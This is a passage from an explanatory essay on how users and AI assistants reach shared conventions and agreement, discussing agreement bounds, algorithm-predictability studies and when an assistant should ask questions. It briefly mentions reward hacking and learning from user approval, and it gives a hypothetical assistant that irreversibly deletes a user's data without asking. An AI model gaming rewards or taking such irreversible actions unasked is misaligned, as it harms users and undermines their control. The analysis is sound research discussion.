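A person could not carry out the human's side by hand, because she would have to remember all her past goals, know what every combination of actions is worth for each of them, and recalculate the plan every round. Software could do this for her, but she would have to enter her goal each time, and if she can do that, she can tell the assistant her goal instead.

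The proof only requires the human to follow a good plan that seldom changes, which is less demanding than following the full algorithm. People do have habits, but it is harder to stick to a plan while the assistant still responds badly. Suppose she presses blue to get a blue object and the assistant brings a red one. Under the algorithm, she would keep pressing blue, but most people would probably try red.

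In the button game, switching does no harm because either convention works. In the block game, it could leave the human in the equilibrium that never produces the wide shape. To change the assistant's behaviour, she would have to keep building beside the column when she wants the wide shape, even though doing so brings her no reward at first.

The learning method also works only if the assistant sees the true reward every round. If the assistant sees a thumbs-up instead, it will learn what the user approves of, including anything she approves of by mistake.

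### Agreement without a common prior

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people can get close to agreement with few messages. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long humans and AI systems would take to reach agreement under weaker assumptions. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), gives bounds for any number of tasks and agents.

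There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own priors over the states. The agents take turns announcing what score they expect, and update on what they hear. They succeed if, for every task, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

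Nayebi's protocol has two stages. The agents first exchange messages until their beliefs could have come from a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue until their expectations agree. The number of messages is at most of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

In the worst case, any protocol needs at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits to succeed. For one user, one assistant, ten tasks and a tolerance of 1/1,000, that is about 400 bits if we ignore constants, or fifty characters of text. For ten agents and a thousand tasks, it is about a million bits. The upper bound grows much faster. Its second term becomes 128 times larger when the number of agents rises from two to four, and a thousand times larger when the number of tasks rises tenfold.

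The number of states can be an even bigger problem, since thirty yes-or-no facts about the world produce more than a billion states. For protocols that work in these two stages and change beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a lower bound that includes a term MN²Dν, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. If the agents start with different priors, the bound therefore rises in proportion to D, the number of states.

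Nayebi concludes that developers should choose a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous, rather than try to encode all human values. The advice is sensible, but the bounds are worst cases, and people who already agree about most things may need far fewer messages. Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in ways its designer didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The main support is a theorem about one family of protocols, in which agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, they may need about a million samples to find the disagreement. That makes some failures very hard to find in advance, but it doesn't show that a particular AI will exploit them.

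When the agents have limited computing power, the guarantees become almost meaningless. For two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances, Nayebi calculates an upper limit on the number of steps to agreement that is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Agreement may still be much quicker.

Nayebi drops the common prior but still makes the demanding assumption that it is common knowledge which states each agent can tell apart. This assumption fails for the train user, who wrongly thinks her assistant can't distinguish a week in which she asked for a quiet carriage from one in which she didn't. She would misinterpret its messages and might never reach the agreement that the theorem guarantees. Agreement also wouldn't make the agents right or give them a convention for the red and blue buttons.

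Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the prior with a track record. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss one patient a day. They take turns giving a probability until they are within ε of each other, and then both see the outcome. Each has to be calibrated given what the other has just said. For example, on all the days when the doctor says 70 percent just after the model has said 40, the event should happen 70 percent of the time.

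If both meet this condition over enough days, they reach agreement within 1/(ε²δ) turns on all but a fraction δ of days. Their final predictions are more accurate than either's first ones, and the improvement is larger after longer conversations. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 turns. The limit falls to 100 turns if they only need to agree on which treatment is best and exchange recommendations instead of numbers.

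Neither the doctor nor the AI needs a prior or a model of the other's reasoning. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model meet the condition, but the doctor has to meet it too, and both must see the outcome every day. A user and an assistant could use this method to agree on whether a train will be late, because they will find out, but not on whether the user objects to the assistant's memory if nothing later settles the question.

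### Rules that people can guess

The train user wouldn't need an explanation of her assistant if it behaved as she expected. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026), 1,250 people tried to predict what an algorithm would do. Those who had worked out its rule exactly were right 97.5 percent of the time, and those who had nearly worked it out, 90 percent. Applying a rule was therefore easy, but only 11 percent of participants came that close to working out the real rule.

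Success depended heavily on the algorithm. The predictable ones were, in the words of the paper's full title, "available, compact, and aligned". Roughly, the rule uses a concept that comes readily to mind, it forms a single idea, and people apply it much as the algorithm does. Of the participants who had such an algorithm, 61 percent worked out all or nearly all of the rule, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the others.

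But accurate predictions don't prove that someone understands the rule. Popowski et al. found that 8 percent of participants got at least 80 percent of their predictions right while using a rule with little or no resemblance to the real one. Like the train user, such a user could have beliefs that fit everything she has seen but fail when she tries something new.

### An assistant for users who don't know the rules

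A literal assistant doesn't require its users to know a convention, but it needs a good prior over their goals and fails people with unusual goals. Training an assistant with varied models of the human, as in the Minecraft experiments, prepares it for more kinds of behaviour. This training still relies on real users resembling some of the models, and it can't determine what the assistant should do when different people mean different things by the same action.

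In that situation, the assistant can ask. In the block game where one user in five wants the wide shape, a block on top means "tall" whether or not the user knows the convention. A block beside the column means "wide" if she knows it, but if she doesn't, she is more likely to want the tall shape. Suppose the assistant asks "wide or tall?" only after a block beside the column, the user answers correctly, and answering takes effort worth half a point. The table shows the average score.

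| Assistant | No users know the convention | Half know it | All know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Asks after a block beside the column | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The assistant that asks always scores close to the best, and it doesn't need an estimate of how many users know the convention. It also still scores well when its prior is wrong. If half of the users want the wide shape and none know the convention, it scores about 1.6, while a literal assistant whose prior is still one in five scores 1. This advantage depends on questions being easy to answer. If no users know the convention and one in five wants the wide shape, asking is better than the literal assistant only if the effort of answering is worth less than two thirds of a point.

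The wording of the question also matters. If the assistant asks "Wide or tall?", the user can see both possibilities and doesn't have to infer anything from the fact that it asked. In the update example, the user couldn't tell from the assistant's question which edition it had, and she could misread the question.

An assistant that asks only when it is unsure will still make mistakes if its model of the user is wrong. The train user wrote three full requests only because she thought her assistant had no memory. From those requests, the assistant estimated only about a 0.1 percent chance that she wanted it to use its memory. Suppose it could permanently delete her past requests, and doing so by mistake would lose 100 points. If a question takes half a point of effort, the assistant should ask whenever it estimates more than a 0.5 percent chance of a mistake. Its estimate is lower, so it deletes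 everything without asking.

A fixed rule to ask before any permanent deletion would prevent this, because it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about her. Each question takes half a point of her effort, so the rule is worthwhile if the assistant would otherwise be wrong more than once in 200 deletions. It works only if the developer knows which actions are irreversible and the user reads each question before answering. If the rule covers too many actions, she may start approving them out of fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Keeping deleted requests for a month would let her undo many mistakes without answering any questions, if she notices them in time.
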